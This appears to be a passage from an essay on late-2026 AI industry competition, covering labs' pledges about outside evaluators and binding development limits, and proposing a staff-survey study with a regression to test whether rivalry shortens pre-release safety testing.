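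OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the voluntary White House accord that the labs signed on 29 September, and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge.

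| Pledge in September 2026 | Position by early December |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluators with access like an employee's | METR has this access; other evaluators have less |
| OpenAI: the same | Four assessors, with less access than promised in Mowshowitz's view |
| White House accord: outside auditors or evaluators | Voluntary, with no real enforcement |
| Amodei's call for common limits on the pace of progress | No new law |

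The last two entries follow Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. The lack of common limits doesn't mean that rivalry prevented them. Some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems, as Amodei acknowledged, and companies can't pass laws themselves. But Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* had already warned in September that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

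Both labs asked for binding rules again on 30 November, within hours of each other. Amodei suggested a law requiring every leading lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people. OpenAI wanted shared standards so that progress could continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. We would expect this from companies that feel trapped by competition, whoever their competitors are. Leaders who mainly wanted to beat each other would gain less from rules that slowed both equally.

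The labs' reluctance about outside evaluators also fits ordinary incentives. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A company would want to protect those from any competitor. Rivalry would be a more likely explanation if a lab refused an evaluator only because the evaluator also worked for one particular opponent. This doesn't appear to have happened, since METR seems to be working with both companies.

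### A study that could separate the explanations

Public episodes are poor evidence because outsiders see only a few of them and can't observe how the people involved felt. Researchers could get better evidence by surveying staff and comparing their answers with what the labs later did.

Suppose several dozen employees at each lab rated every other lab as a rival from 0 to 10, as the student sportswriters did for basketball teams. They would need to answer anonymously, and before the releases that the researchers planned to study. The researchers would then remove each lab's general tendency to feel rivalry and to attract it. With four labs, a simple comparison does this for one pair:

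*(OpenAI's rating of Anthropic − OpenAI's rating of Google) − (xAI's rating of Anthropic − xAI's rating of Google)*

If the ratings were, hypothetically, 9, 7, 5 and 6, the result would be (9 − 7) − (5 − 6) = 3. OpenAI's staff would feel 3 points more rivalry toward Anthropic, relative to Google, than xAI's staff would.

Four labs would give only 12 average ratings. Estimating the overall average and each lab's two tendencies would use up seven of them, leaving five independent pieces of information about particular pairs. A larger group would be much better, since adding Meta, Microsoft and two other developers would give 56 ratings and leave 41 such pieces.

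The researchers would also need each lab's release dates and the number of days it spent testing each model. They could then estimate:

*days of testing = lab's usual time + a × threat from the competitor about to release + b × relationship effect toward that competitor + error*

The measure of threat could combine the gap in capability scores with the share of customers the two labs have in common. *b* should be about zero if only ordinary incentives matter, and negative if rivalry makes labs less careful. A negative *b* would mean that a lab tests for less time when its rival is about to launch than when an equally threatening competitor is. The same method could show whether labs bring launches forward more for some competitors than for others.

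The main difficulty would be the small number of releases. Amar Ujala counted 44 major models from four companies over most of 2026. Suppose testing times typically vary by about 14 days, and half of the releases come when a strong rival is about to launch. One year of data would then reliably reveal only differences of about 12 days or more. Three years of data would lower that threshold to about a week, but the labs' relationships might change in the meantime. A large *b* could also have other causes, such as a practical threat that the researchers had not measured. The experiment in which managers are randomly assigned to read about an old rival or a newcomer would help with this.

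Access used to be the hardest part but may now be easier. METR's staff can already see many of Anthropic's internal systems, and METR has proposed that all developers allow private interviews with employees. Evaluators with this access could record how long a lab planned to test a model and how long it actually tested it. More than a thousand employees signed a public statement about competitive pressure, so some would probably answer an anonymous survey.

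No study of this kind seems to have been published, although a lab could have surveyed its own staff privately.
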